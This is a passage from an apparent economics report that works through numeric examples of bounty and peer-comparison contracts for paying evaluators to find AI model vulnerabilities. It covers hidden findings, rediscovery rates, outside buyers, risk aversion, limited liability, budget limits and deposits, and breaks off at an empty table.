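Suppose two evaluators test the same system for a particular vulnerability. Both find it with probability 0.2, only the first finds it with probability 0.1, only the second finds it with probability 0.1, and neither finds it with probability 0.6. Testing costs each evaluator $6,000. An evaluator who finds the vulnerability gains $10,000 by hiding it, whatever the other evaluator does. Assume for now that both evaluators actually test.

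The sponsor might pay $6,000 for an empty report to cover the costs of an evaluator who finds nothing. An evaluator who finds a vulnerability and hides it would then collect the $6,000 and keep a secret worth $10,000. The bounty must therefore be at least $16,000 for reporting to pay as well as silence.

The sponsor can lower this by using the other evaluator's report. Each evaluator finds the vulnerability 30% of the time. If one has found it, the other has too with probability 0.2/0.3, or two thirds. If one has found nothing, the other has also found nothing with probability 0.6/0.7, or six sevenths. So let the sponsor pay $7,000 for an empty report, but only if the other evaluator's report is empty too. An honest evaluator with nothing to show expects

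6/7 × 7,000 = 6,000,

the same as before. A finder who stays silent expects

1/3 × 7,000 + 10,000 ≈ 12,333,

because the other evaluator will probably spoil the payment by demonstrating the vulnerability. The bounty can fall from $16,000 to about $12,333, and the sponsor's average cost per evaluator falls from $9,000 to $7,900.

This contract uses the same difference in beliefs as the bets on reservation values, but it is easier to design because only finders can lie. The sponsor just has to make the payment for silence unattractive to them. The contract still relies on the other evaluator's honesty, and two finders who agreed to stay silent would both collect the payment.

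### When the sponsor cannot see whether anyone tested

An evaluator can also send an empty report without testing anything. This costs nothing and, under either contract above, pays well. The bounty therefore also has to be high enough to make testing worthwhile.

With the flat $6,000, an idle evaluator earns $6,000 for certain. One who tests and reports honestly must do at least as well, so if B is the bounty,

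0.3B + 0.7 × 6,000 − 6,000 ≥ 6,000,

which gives B ≥ 26,000. With the conditional $7,000, an idle evaluator collects whenever the other finds nothing, which happens 70% of the time, so

0.3B + 0.6 × 7,000 − 6,000 ≥ 0.7 × 7,000,

which gives B ≥ 22,333. If the sponsor pays nothing for an empty report, an idle evaluator earns nothing, and the requirement is only that 0.3B covers the $6,000 cost of testing. A bounty of $20,000 is enough. It is also twice what a finder would gain by hiding the vulnerability, so honesty takes care of itself.

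| Pay for an empty report | Bounty needed for honesty alone | Bounty needed for honesty and testing | Average cost per evaluator with testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | $16,000 | $26,000 | $12,000 |
| $7,000 if the other report is empty too | $12,333 | $22,333 | $10,900 |
| Nothing | $10,000 | $20,000 | $6,000 |

No contract can cost less than the pure bounty, because no evaluator will take part and test for less than $6,000 on average. Each dollar of flat pay for silence adds a dollar to the average cost. An evaluator who does no testing gets that dollar for sure, so the sponsor must also give one who tests an extra dollar on average. Making the payment conditional reduces the added cost to 70 cents.

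So if evaluators care only about their average pay, the sponsor should not pay evaluators who report nothing. But under the pure bounty, an honest evaluator spends $6,000 on testing and gets nothing back 70% of the time. A small firm may refuse such terms or demand a much higher bounty. Paying for silence insures the firm against finding nothing. Like other insurance, it also weakens the incentive to avoid the loss, because an evaluator can skip the testing, report nothing and still be paid.

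The sponsor can insure evaluators more cheaply if it can check that they did the work. For example, it could have them test on its own machines and keep the logs, or plant vulnerabilities that a real search would find. If it can be sure they did the work, it could pay $3,000 for an empty report and $13,000 for a finding. An evaluator who finds a vulnerability then gains nothing by hiding it, and the average cost is again $6,000, but the evaluator's pay varies by $10,000 rather than $20,000.

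In *Online Information Acquisition*, Cacciamani, Castiglioni and Gatti (2024) study the general problem of paying several agents to gather costly information. The principal recommends an effort level to each agent, the agents report what they learn, and each receives a payment between zero and a fixed maximum. The payment can also depend on the truth, which comes out afterwards. Cacciamani and colleagues prove that the best contract must sometimes tie one agent's pay to the others' reports. But if the agents' signals are independent once the truth is fixed, the principal loses nothing by paying each agent without regard to the others' reports.

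For evaluators, this result has different implications for the two sources of correlation described earlier. If their findings are correlated only because both can find a vulnerability that exists, linking their pay adds nothing, provided the sponsor eventually learns the truth. If they also share a toolkit and its blind spots, linking their pay may help. The condition that the sponsor learns the truth is hard to meet, because a sponsor may never learn that an empty report was wrong unless someone else finds what the evaluator missed. In the worked example, the other evaluator's report is used in place of the truth.

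Linked pay is also riskier for a sponsor that does not know its evaluators well. If the sponsor misjudges their costs or accuracy, honesty may no longer be their best choice. Each evaluator's best choice then depends on what the others do, and the sponsor cannot predict the result. Cacciamani and colleagues therefore designed a learning procedure that starts with separate payments and links them only when its estimates are good enough to guarantee honesty. Over T rounds, the procedure's total shortfall against the best contract grows roughly in proportion to T^(2/3), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

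### When two evaluators find the same vulnerability

The pure bounty pays $20,000 to each finder, so the sponsor pays twice for the same vulnerability 20% of the time. It could instead offer one prize, which the finders split equally or draw lots for. A finder then has a one-third chance of being alone and keeping the whole prize, and a two-thirds chance of getting half of it on average:

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

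An evaluator that finds the vulnerability expects two thirds of the prize, so the prize must be $30,000 to give the same incentive as a $20,000 bounty. At least one evaluator finds the vulnerability 40% of the time, so the sponsor pays $12,000 on average. Two separate bounties would also cost $12,000 on average, since each evaluator has a 30% chance of earning $20,000. The duplicate rule does not change the total because each evaluator will test only if it expects to earn at least $6,000.

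A single prize does have the practical advantage that evaluators can't increase the total payout by sharing a finding. If every finder collects a full bounty, an evaluator who finds a vulnerability can tell the other evaluator about it, and both can claim the full amount.

The more the two evaluators' findings overlap, the less the sponsor gets for its $12,000. If their findings were independent, at least one of them would find the vulnerability 51% of the time, at a cost of about $23,500 per vulnerability found. With the overlap in the example, that falls to 40% of the time, at $30,000. If they always found the same things, it would be 30% of the time, at $40,000. The second evaluator in the example therefore adds ten percentage points to the chance of success for $6,000, or $60,000 for each additional vulnerability found. The sponsor also doesn't need the second evaluator to keep the first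 honest, because the pure bounty already does that without comparing reports.

The sponsor also has to decide what counts as a duplicate. For ordinary software, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counts a vulnerability as rediscovered if someone finds the same flaw or a closely related one that is functionally identical. This definition is harder to apply to jailbreaks, because two differently worded prompts may rely on the same trick, yet a patch may stop only one of them. If the sponsor decides after seeing the reports, it can save money by calling them duplicates, and evaluators who expect this will treat the prize as smaller than advertised.

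*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) shows that inviting more people to compete for a single prize sometimes lowers the chance that anyone finds the object they are searching for. In its model, each person invited has a private cost of searching and decides whether to take part, and the prize goes to a randomly chosen person among those who find the object. In equilibrium, people search only if their cost is below a threshold, which falls as others become more likely to search. Even an unlimited crowd may fail to find the object unless some people can search for free or enjoy searching.

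To see how that can happen, suppose a vulnerability certainly exists, each searcher independently finds it with probability 0.3, the prize is $30,000, and searching costs between $6,000 and $6,500, depending on the person. If the sponsor invites three people, each expects to win at least $6,570, so all three search, and the chance that at least one finds the vulnerability is 66%. If the sponsor invites an unlimited number of people, they join until the expected winnings fall to $6,000. About 2.9 people search on average, but because nobody coordinates them, sometimes six search and sometimes none do. The chance of finding the vulnerability drops to 58%.

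Gersbach and colleagues also find that a single prize gives the highest chance of success, although it isn't always the best choice for a sponsor that also counts the payout. Their model excludes hiding, because anyone who finds the object claims the prize.

### Rediscovery and the value of a secret

So far, hiding a vulnerability has been worth $10,000 whatever the other evaluator does. But a secret often loses its value when someone else reports the vulnerability and the developer patches it. If the secret becomes worthless, a silent finder in the example has only a one-third chance of keeping the $10,000, so hiding is worth about $3,333 on average. The bounty needed for honesty alone then falls from $16,000 to $9,333 with the flat $6,000 for an empty report, and from $12,333 to $5,667 with the conditional $7,000. That $5,667 is less than the $6,000 that an honest evaluator with nothing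 to report expects, but the finder still reports because it knows that the other evaluator has probably found the vulnerability too.

This doesn't lower the $20,000 bounty that makes testing worthwhile. It matters more to independent researchers who have already finished testing and are deciding what to do with the result. It also matters to brokers, who should offer less for a technique that others are likely to find.

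The best-known figures on how often people rediscover vulnerabilities come from two 2017 studies of ordinary software. The studies contributed to a dispute over whether the US government should disclose the vulnerabilities it finds or keep them secret.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, Ablon and Bogart studied 207 exploits that a private research group developed between 2002 and 2016. Clary (2017) reports in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that the chance of somebody else independently discovering the vulnerability behind a given exploit was 5.7% within a year and under 1% within ninety days. Over the whole period, 40% of the vulnerabilities became public. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years, but according to The Intercept (2017), about a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted ten years or more.

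Herr and colleagues looked for duplicate reports in software vendors' records and at first found much more rediscovery. In the July 2017 version of their paper, which covered more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, they estimated that at least two parties independently discovered 15% to 20% of them within a year. They also suggested that up to a third of the previously unknown vulnerabilities attackers used each year might be rediscoveries of ones the US government had kept secret.

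Herr and Schneier (2017) qualified both claims within weeks in *What You See Is What You Get*. They acknowledged that many of the Chrome duplicates were not rediscoveries. Google's automated testing system had generated some of them, and others were repeat reports by the same person. They also admitted that they had overstated the claim about government secrets, which was at best a thought experiment.

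The October version covers about 2,600 vulnerabilities and reports an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. An earlier study by Ozment, which Herr and colleagues cite, found a rate of just under 8% in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004.

The remaining gap between 5.7% and 12.7% may reflect differences in what the studies measured. The RAND figure is an annual rate for exploits that one group had kept private, and Clary warns that the dataset is small and may be unusual. Herr and colleagues used periods of different lengths and counted duplicates of vulnerabilities that people had already disclosed to vendors. At the Black Hat security conference, Ablon cautioned that the choice of time interval can change the rate considerably. In the revised data, more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within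 a month of the first disclosure, which suggests that people often find the same bug at about the same time. Two evaluators who test the same release in the same weeks are probably more like the bug hunters in those records than like the group that RAND studied, which is closer to a broker holding an exploit for years.

Both rates are far below the two-thirds overlap in the worked example. If a $10,000 secret becomes worthless on rediscovery, a 5.7% chance of rediscovery lowers its value to $9,430, and a 12.7% chance lowers it to $8,730. Neither reduction would let the sponsor cut its bounty by much. Conditional pay for silence would also do little, because the other evaluator would seldom find the same vulnerability and so the silent finder would seldom lose that pay.

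Evaluators may find the same jailbreak more often than researchers find the same browser bug, because many people try similar prompts on the same few AI models and automated tools can repeat each other's discoveries, as Google's did in the Chrome records. Neither study measured overlap among jailbreaks, so a sponsor that wants to rely on it should estimate it from its own evaluators' past reports rather than from data on browser bugs.

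### When someone outbids the bounty

Herr and colleagues note that malicious buyers are almost always willing to pay more for a vulnerability than the software's vendor is, sometimes much more. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* includes such buyers indirectly. Ethical and malicious hackers race to find a severe vulnerability, and a malicious hacker who finds it first expects an illicit gain, which may come from ransomware, stolen data or selling an exploit.

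In this model, if attackers and ethical hackers have the same search costs, the vendor's best bounty rises by 50 cents for every extra dollar that an attacker expects to gain. It falls by 50 cents for every dollar's worth of reputation that an ethical hacker gets from a finding, so public credit can replace some of the cash. If AI tools reduce attackers' search costs more than ethical hackers', the best bounty rises. If the attackers' advantage is too large, the vendor offers no bounties for severe vulnerabilities, because making ethical hackers more likely to find them first would cost more than it is worth.

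However, a sponsor can't use the 50-cent rule to work out how to stop finders from selling, because the model's hackers are either ethical or malicious throughout and never choose between buyers after finding a vulnerability. If finders can choose, the sponsor must match the outside offer in full once it exceeds the bounty needed for testing.

Suppose, for example, that a buyer pays $30,000 on the spot, so that later rediscovery is the buyer's problem. The $20,000 bounty no longer works. A bounty of $30,000 does, but its average cost is $9,000 per evaluator, which is $3,000 more than testing costs. The sponsor can avoid the extra expense by penalising silence. Let an evaluator who sends an empty report owe $10,000 if the other evaluator demonstrates the vulnerability. A finder who sells now expects

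30,000 − 2/3 × 10,000 ≈ 23,333,

so a bounty of $23,333 is enough. An evaluator who tests and reports honestly earns the bounty 30% of the time and owes the penalty 10% of the time, which comes to $6,000 on average and just covers the cost of testing. An idle evaluator expects to lose $3,000.

This saving depends on the sponsor controlling access to the model, as it does before release. If the model is already public, an evaluator can refuse the contract, test anyway and sell what it finds, for an average profit of $3,000. The sponsor then has to offer at least as much. The penalty also falls on honest evaluators. One in seven of those who search properly and find nothing will owe $10,000 because the other evaluator happened to find a vulnerability, on top of the $6,000 they spent on testing.

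## Theory: risk aversion, limited liability and budget caps

The penalty for silence and the bets on reservation values work only if evaluators can pay what they owe and care only about their average pay, and if the sponsor can pay whatever the bets require. Dropping these assumptions one at a time, for the two finders with reservation values of $2,000 or $10,000, shows how much of the saving remains.

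### When pay cannot be negative

With q = 0.8, the original bet pays a finder who claims $10,000 either $12,667 or −$667, depending on what the other finder claims. Suppose the sponsor has no way to collect the $667. The harshest contract it can then write pays nothing when the claims differ. An honest high type must still expect $10,000, so the payment when both claim high is 10,000/q, or $12,500. A low type who lies receives that payment with probability 1 − q and expects

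10,000(1 − q)/q,

which is $2,500. The sponsor must therefore pay low types $2,500 for an honest claim, which leaves them a rent of $500.

For other values of q, the rent is 10,000(1 − q)/q − 2,000, or zero if that is negative. It reaches zero at q = 5/6.

| Chance that the other shares one's type (q) | High claim, other claims high | High claim, other claims low | Rent left to a low type | Average cost per finding |
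|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | $11,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| 0.80 | $12,500 | $0 | $500 | $6,250 |
| 0.70 | $14,286 | $0 | $2,286 | $7,143 |
| 0.60 | $16,667 | $0 | $4,667 | $8,333 |
| 0.55 | $18,182 | $0 | $6,182 | $9,091 |
| 0.51 | $19,608 | $0 | $7,608 | $9,804 |

Without the floor, the rent jumps from $8,000 to zero as soon as q rises above one half. With the floor, the rent falls gradually, and a weak correlation is worth very little. Robert proved a general version of this for auctions in 1991. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) describes the result as showing that the best mechanism under limited liability changes continuously with the distribution of information, so independent information is a limit of the correlated case.

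Pesendorfer extends the result to people affected by a polluting plant, who each know how much the pollution bothers them and gain by overstating it. He assumes compensation cannot be negative. In his two-type model, the cheapest scheme pays people who claim a high cost only if everyone claims a high cost. For two people, this scheme is the contract in the table.

He also finds that the rent shrinks as the number of people grows, because someone with a low cost thinks it less likely that everyone else has a high one. For example, suppose each finder has a high offer with the same unknown probability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two finders then have the same type two thirds of the time. If a high claim pays only when all n finders make one, a low type who lies expects $10,000/n. The rent is $3,000 with two finders, $500 with four and zero with five. But with five finders, the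 contract pays an honest high type $30,000 one time in three and nothing otherwise.

That is limited liability only in a narrow sense. A finder that has a $10,000 offer for a finding, but hands it over and receives nothing, has lost $10,000 even though its pay was never negative. *Contractual Design with Correlated Information under Limited Liability* (Demougin and Garvie, 1991) considers a floor on the payment and a floor on the agent's profit. The floor on payments matters only if the signal the principal uses to check reports depends too weakly on the agent's type, which in the finders' case means q below 5/6. The floor on profits matters however informative the signal is.

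If the sponsor must leave no finder worse off than its reservation value, a high claim has to pay at least $10,000 in every case. A sponsor that buys every finding is then back to the full $8,000 rent. It can still use the other claim to decide whether to buy. Suppose it pays $10,000 for a high claim if the other finder also claims high, and otherwise declines to buy. A low type who lies expects

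0.2 × 10,000 + 0.8 × 2,000 = 3,600,

so the sponsor pays $3,600 for a low claim. If it values a report at $15,000, it earns $7,700 per finding on average, compared with $5,000 under the high bounty and $6,500 under the low one. It misses one finding in ten. This fits the general result of Demougin and Garvie, whose principal can also vary how much it buys, and who find that welfare under this floor rises with the informativeness of the signal.

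A floor also rules out the penalty for silence, so a sponsor competing with a $30,000 outside offer must again match it in full. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb describe the same difficulty in a model of hidden effort, in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*. A signal about an agent's effort can be useless for setting pay, because an agent who is already getting zero cannot get less. Under a pure bounty, an evaluator with an empty report already gets nothing, so its pay cannot fall when another evaluator demonstrates the vulnerability it missed or hid.

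Most sponsors face both problems, since they know neither how hard an evaluator worked nor what payment it would accept. *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability* (Martimort, Poudou and Thomas, 2025) studies a single seller with a private cost and hidden effort. It finds that the best contract always mixes features of the solutions to each problem alone, and may offer the least efficient sellers identical terms. A sponsor therefore can't design one payment for effort and another for honesty about price, then add them together.

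### A cap on what each evaluator can receive

Procurement rules or a published maximum bounty may also limit pay from above. Suppose q = 0.8 and the sponsor can pay an evaluator at most $12,000. A high claim then earns $12,000 if the other finder claims high, and for an honest high type to expect $10,000 it must earn $2,000 otherwise:

0.8 × 12,000 + 0.2 × 2,000 = 10,000.

A low type who lies expects

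0.2 × 12,000 + 0.8 × 2,000 = 4,000,

which is a rent of $2,000. With a cap of $11,000, the lower payment rises to $6,000 and the rent to $5,000. With a cap of $10,000, the high claim pays the same in both cases and the whole $8,000 rent is back.

When the sponsor takes a dollar away from the more likely outcome for honest finders, it has to add four dollars to the less likely one to keep them participating. That outcome is the more likely one for a liar, so each dollar off the cap adds three dollars to the rent. Even a cap well above the highest reservation value can therefore be expensive.

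Kosmopoulou and Williams (1998), in *The robustness of the independent private value model in Bayesian mechanism design*, prove a related result for group decisions. They look for a mechanism that makes efficient decisions, induces honesty, balances its budget on average and gives everyone a reason to join. Earlier work had shown that correlated information could make such a mechanism possible in settings where independent information makes it impossible. Kosmopoulou and Williams show that this depends as much on large payments as on correlation. If payments are bounded, a small amount of correlation is not enough to make the mechanism possible. They take this as support for the common practice of assuming independence. That is reasonable when correlation is weak, but we can infer little from it about finders with q = 0.9. The peer scores that Bergemann and colleagues designed for AI agents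 avoid the problem only because their rewards have no upper limit.

### What a risk-averse evaluator charges for a bet

A risk-averse evaluator accepts a gamble only if it pays more on average than the evaluator would accept for certain. The extra amount is the risk premium. A common approximation is

risk premium ≈ ½ × r × variance of pay,

where r, the coefficient of risk aversion, measures how much the evaluator dislikes risk. An evaluator with r = 0.0001 per dollar would pay about $50 to avoid a coin toss for $1,000.

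Under the original bet, the two payments for a high claim differ by 8,000/(2q − 1), so the variance is

q(1 − q) × [8,000/(2q − 1)]².

At q = 0.8, the variance is about 28.4 million and the premium is $1,422. The sponsor has to add the premium to both payments for a high claim, which raises its average cost per finding from $6,000 to $6,711. That is still nearly $3,300 less than the flat bounty. At q = 0.55, the variance is 1.584 billion and the premium is $79,200, about ten times the rent the bet was meant to recover.

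The sponsor can use a smaller bet and leave low types some rent. Let D be the gap between the two payments for a high claim. An honest high type and a lying low type face the same two payments at opposite odds, so the variance is the same for both. Raising the payments to compensate the honest type therefore compensates the liar just as much, and the premium cancels out when a low type compares lying with honesty. The bet still lowers the liar's expected pay by (2q − 1)D relative to an honest high type's, and the sponsor can reduce the pay for a low claim by that amount. Since half the finders are of each type, its average saving per finding is

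½(2q − 1)D − ¼rq(1 − q)D².

The saving is largest when

D = (2q − 1)/[rq(1 − q)].

At q = 0.55, the best gap is about $4,040, one twentieth of the gap in the full bet. A high claim pays about $12,020 if the other finder claims high and $7,980 if it claims low. A low claim pays $9,596. The average cost is $9,899, so this complicated scheme saves only about $100 per evaluator.

At q = 0.8, the formula gives a gap of $37,500. The full bet requires a gap of only $13,333, so the sponsor should use the full bet. The two gaps are equal when q is about 0.70. The sponsor does best to remove the whole rent when q is higher than that, and the compromise is cheaper when q is lower.

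The variance formula is accurate only for small gambles. Its $79,200 figure can't be right, because the worst outcome of that bet is only $44,000 below its average. If evaluators have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), meaning that their dislike of a given gamble does not depend on how rich they are, an exact calculation puts the premium for the full bet at q = 0.55 at about $36,000. But this makes the bet look better than it is, because the $36,000 also offsets some of a liar's losses. Under CARA, no bet at q = 0.55, however large, can remove more than about a quarter of the $8,000 rent. The small compromise bet still saves about $100. At q = 0.8, an exact calculation puts the average cost at about $7,130 rather than $6,711.

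Eső (2005), in *An optimal auction with correlated values and risk aversion*, studies buyers with this kind of risk aversion and one of two possible valuations. The best auction gives the seller the whole surplus whenever the correlation is stronger than 1/3, however risk averse the buyers are. The condition is less favourable with finders, because at r = 0.0001 the sponsor can eliminate the rent only if q is above about 0.69, a correlation of about 0.38, and this threshold rises with risk aversion. One likely reason for the difference is that a buyer who understates its valuation often fails to get the object and so gains nothing from the lie, whereas a finder who overstates its price sells to the sponsor every time.

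Kumru and Yektas (2008) explain in *Optimal Multi-Object Auctions with Risk Averse Buyers* that when the correlation is too weak, the best auction leaves eager buyers some surplus because it must protect them from risk. The compromise contract does much the same for low-value finders, who receive a guaranteed payment above their reservation value. Kumru and Yektas's own analysis covers buyers with independent valuations. They conclude that making one buyer's payment depend on another's report is not optimal in that case, because the comparison adds risk without providing any information.

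The following table puts the restrictions side by side, using the variance approximation for risk aversion.

| Contract and restriction | Average cost per finding, q = 0.8 | Average cost per finding, q = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat bounty | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bet, no restriction | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Bet, pay never negative | $6,250 | $9,091 |
| Bet, pay between zero and $12,000 | $7,000 | $9,778 |
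| Bet, risk aversion of 0.0001 | $6,711 | $9,899 |

### Risk aversion and the pure bounty

Risk aversion weakens the pure bounty for finding a vulnerability even more. In the earlier example, testing costs $6,000, an evaluator finds something 30% of the time, and a $20,000 bounty makes testing just worthwhile for a risk-neutral evaluator. An evaluator with CARA and r = 0.0001 would pay at most about $3,570 for a 30% chance at a prize of any size, so no bounty, however large, would persuade it to spend $6,000 on testing.

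If the sponsor can verify that the evaluator did the work, it can pay about $3,900 for an empty report and $13,900 for a finding, which keeps the $10,000 difference that makes hiding a finding unprofitable. It then pays about $6,900 on average, only $900 more than the cost of testing.

If the sponsor can't verify the work, flat pay for an empty report doesn't help, and the sponsor has to base pay on a comparison with the other evaluator's report. Suppose the sponsor pays $26,600 for a finding, $16,000 for an empty report if the other report is also empty, and nothing for an empty report if the other evaluator demonstrates the vulnerability. An idle evaluator has a 30% chance of getting nothing. Testing cuts that chance to 10%, so it now reduces the evaluator's risk of a bad outcome instead of adding to it. These payments are just enough to make testing worthwhile, but they cost the sponsor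 an average of about $17,600 per evaluator. In this example, being able to verify the work of risk-averse evaluators is worth more than $10,000 per evaluator to the sponsor.

### When total spending has a limit

A mechanism is called budget-feasible if it never spends more than a fixed total, which is different from capping each payment. The flat bounty for two findings always costs $20,000. The original bet costs $12,000 on average, but its total varies with the claims. At q = 0.8, the sponsor pays $25,333 if both finders claim high, $4,000 if both claim low and $1,333 if they differ.

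A fund with exactly $20,000 can therefore afford the more expensive contract but not the cheaper one. It can pay two high claimants at most $10,000 each on average, which leaves no bonus for agreeing. The sponsor then can't penalize them for disagreeing either, so low types keep the full $8,000 rent. A total budget of $24,000 has the same effect as a $12,000 cap on each evaluator.

A sponsor can budget more easily if it runs the contract for many pairs of finders. With a hundred independent pairs, the total averages $1.2 million with a standard deviation of about $109,000, so a reserve of a few hundred thousand dollars would nearly always be enough. But pairs are unlikely to be independent if the same brokers set the outside offers. When those brokers raise their prices, most finders will claim high at the same time, and the total could approach $2.5 million. A sponsor that fears this may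 prefer a contract with steadier payments, even if evaluators would accept the bets. Eső notes that a sufficiently risk-averse seller would not use a mechanism that extracts the full rent at any positive correlation, even with risk-neutral buyers.

Pesendorfer compares a government that only has to break even on average with one that must always cover all compensation from the plant's revenue. When many people are affected, the government that breaks even on average can reach the efficient decision. For the government with the stricter budget, he shows only that the plant still operates with positive probability.

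### When payments must balance exactly

The strictest budget rule requires the side payments to sum to zero, so that whatever one evaluator loses goes to another. In the original bet, both finders receive a bonus of $2,667 when both claim high. If there are only two evaluators and they are treated alike, neither can fund the other's bonus. A third evaluator could take the other side of the bet. This would give it no new reason to lie, because its own report would not affect what it pays. But what it expects to pay depends on its beliefs about the other two, so the sponsor may have to compensate it for joining.

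Odahara (2026), in *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, lists work by Aoyagi (1998) and by Kosenok and Severinov (2008) among the Bayesian approaches to this problem, some of which base transfers on correlated information. Odahara instead uses uncertainty about the payment rule. The designer publishes several rules, each of which balances the budget exactly. After everyone has reported, a procedure that ignores the reports picks one of the rules. Each person judges the set of rules by the one that is worst for them.

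His example is a second-price auction with bids of 9, 6 and 1. Normally the highest bidder pays 6, which the auctioneer keeps. Under rule A, the winner pays 6 and each loser receives 3. Under rule B, nobody pays or receives anything. The winner does worse under rule A and the losers do worse under rule B, so each bidder's worst-case payment is the same as in the original auction. Bidders who consider only the worst case therefore have the same incentives as before, although the auctioneer now keeps nothing.

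The argument depends heavily on that pessimism. If everyone knows the exact probability of each rule, and every rule has some chance of being used, the method works only for payments that already balanced. Odahara also points out that some lies leave a bidder's worst case unchanged and improve every other case. Evaluators who repeatedly work for the same sponsor would learn how often it uses each rule, so the method suits one-off settlements better than a standing bounty programme.

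The method also starts from rules that collect at least as much as they pay out, whereas a sponsor pays evaluators. To use it, the sponsor would have to put $25,333 into a pot for each pair and let the finders share whatever the bet did not use. That is more than two flat bounties cost. Exact balance therefore makes little sense for a sponsor that can keep unspent money. However, an intermediary whose account always nets to zero has no direct financial interest in how a case is settled, an advantage Odahara mentions for clearinghouses.

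### Deposits

If evaluators cannot be relied on to pay what they owe, the sponsor can ask for the money in advance. Let a finder who claims $10,000 put down a deposit K and forfeit it if the other finder claims $2,000. The payment on a match rises to keep honest high types willing to take part, and the rent left to low types becomes

10,000(1 − q)/q − 2,000 − K(2q − 1)/q,

until it reaches zero. At q = 0.8, each dollar of deposit removes 75 cents of rent, so $667 is enough. At q = 0.55, each dollar removes only 18 cents, and the sponsor needs a deposit of $34,000.

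Gary-Bobo and Spiegel (2006), in *Optimal State Contingent Regulation Under Limited Liability*, find the same trade-off when a regulated firm knows its costs but the regulator doesn't. The regulator can still do as well as if it knew the costs, provided that outside events reveal enough about them, the firm can bear a large enough loss, or the two together are sufficient.

A larger deposit is usually necessary when there are more than two types. Suppose one finder might be the third type described earlier, with an uninformative offer of $5,000. At q = 0.8, the original bet would give it $6,000 on average for falsely claiming $10,000. To prevent this, the sponsor must pay $13,333 on a match and otherwise take a deposit of $3,333, five times the original.

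Danau and Vinella analyse a further problem, caused by intermediate types, in *On the Optimal Use of Correlated Information in Contractual Design under Limited Liability*. A bet that stops low types from claiming to be the middle type can attract high types to the same claim, because their beliefs lie on the other side of the middle type's. With three possible signals, a contract with three levels of profit for the middle type can sometimes deter both when a contract with two levels can't. If the loss an agent can bear is below a cut-off, the principal has to give up some rent or accept some inefficiency. In the cases Danau and Vinella solve, leaving rent to only one type is generally best.

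The interest on a deposit is a minor cost, since at q = 0.55 the deposit pays for itself as long as tying up a dollar until settlement costs less than 18 cents. Raising the deposit is a bigger problem. A consultancy may be able to put up $34,000 per finding, but many independent researchers can't, and a risk-averse evaluator who has the money will still demand a premium for putting it at stake.

Deposits also give the sponsor a reason to cheat, because it keeps the deposit whenever the other finder makes a low claim and may be the only party that sees both claims. Evaluators would need an independent organiser to hold the money and confirm what the other finder reported.

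### Pooling, larger organisations and insurance

An evaluator with many findings can offset losses on some with gains on others, so the full bet is easier to enforce if the floor applies to total pay instead of to each payment. At q = 0.55, a high type with ten independent findings has a 26% chance of owing money overall, and one with a hundred has a chance below 1%. At q = 0.8, an evaluator with two findings owes money only if it loses both bets, which happens 4% of the time.

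Pooling works only if the bets are independent. If an evaluator values all its findings highly because of one private buyer, and the other evaluator has never dealt with that buyer, all the bets may fail together. Pooling also delays payment until there are enough findings to settle.

Pooling reduces the risk premium per finding only if more people share the risk. For a single evaluator with CARA, ten independent bets carry ten times the premium of one. Ten equal partners who each have a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.0001 together behave as if the coefficient were 0.00001. At q = 0.55, the best compromise bet then saves about $1,010 per finding instead of $100. With a hundred partners, the full bet becomes worthwhile and saves about $3,600.

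This favours contracts with large testing firms, but large firms can also be risk averse. Kumru and Yektas list several reasons why firms may be risk averse, including undiversified owners, limited cash, taxes that rise faster than profit, and managers whose pay depends on the firm's results. A testing firm whose staff earn a share of each bounty may have all of these. Limiting a programme to large firms would also exclude independent researchers, and the sponsor would miss any vulnerabilities that only they would have found.

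Insuring evaluators against losing the bet defeats its purpose. At q = 0.8, a policy that pays $13,333 when the claims differ has a fair price of $2,667 for an honest high type, who then receives $10,000 in every case. A low type who lies can buy the same policy and also receive $10,000 in every case. The insurer pays out on 80% of the liars' policies and loses an average of $8,000 on each liar. It now pays the rent that the sponsor was trying to avoid. A policy that covers half the gap restores half the rent. Insurers could safely cover only risks unrelated to an evaluator's honesty, and sponsors would have to forbid evaluators from insuring the rest.

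None of these remedies is needed when evaluators' values are strongly correlated. At q = 0.9, the full bet requires no deposit, and its risk premium is only about $450. Yet sellers seem to avoid such contracts even then. Amarante quotes Crémer as saying that he would not use one of these auctions himself, and that the puzzle is why. Crémer did not think very high payments under weak correlation were a good enough explanation, because sellers also use ordinary auctions in many cases where the correlation is quite high.

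## Theory: mistaken beliefs and coordinated evaluators

Sellers may also avoid such contracts because they rarely know the odds that the payments depend on. A sponsor has no obvious way to find out how often two finders share a reservation value, or what finders believe about each other. Even with the right odds, the payments work only if each evaluator expects the others to be honest.

### Getting the correlation wrong

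Suppose the sponsor writes the original bet for q = 0.8, so that a high claim earns $12,667 if the other finder also claims high and costs $667 otherwise. If q is really 0.7, an honest high type expects

0.7 × 12,667 − 0.3 × 667 ≈ 8,667,

and sells to its private buyer instead. A low type who lies expects about $3,333, which beats the $2,000 it would get for honesty. So the sponsor loses the findings that somebody else badly wants and gives the remaining finders a reason to lie. If q is really 0.9, nobody leaves or lies, and the sponsor merely overpays honest high types by $1,333.

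For each percentage point by which the sponsor overestimates q, an honest high type loses one hundredth of the gap between the two payments. That loss is $133 for a bet designed for q = 0.8, $800 for q = 0.55, and $4,000 for q = 0.51. The sponsor therefore needs the most accurate estimates, as well as the largest bets, when correlations are weak. To estimate a q of 0.55 with a standard error of one percentage point, it would need about 2,500 pairs of past findings, along with the finders' true reservation values, which it never observes.

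Charging a fee that depends only on the other finder's claim doesn't solve this, because the high type still expects $8,667 and still leaves.

Overestimating q does more damage than underestimating it, so a cautious sponsor can write the contract for the lowest q it considers possible. That contract also works for every higher q, but it costs the sponsor more.

| Lowest q at which the contract works | High claim, other claims high | High claim, other claims low | Average cost per finding if q is really 0.8 |
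|---|---|---|---|
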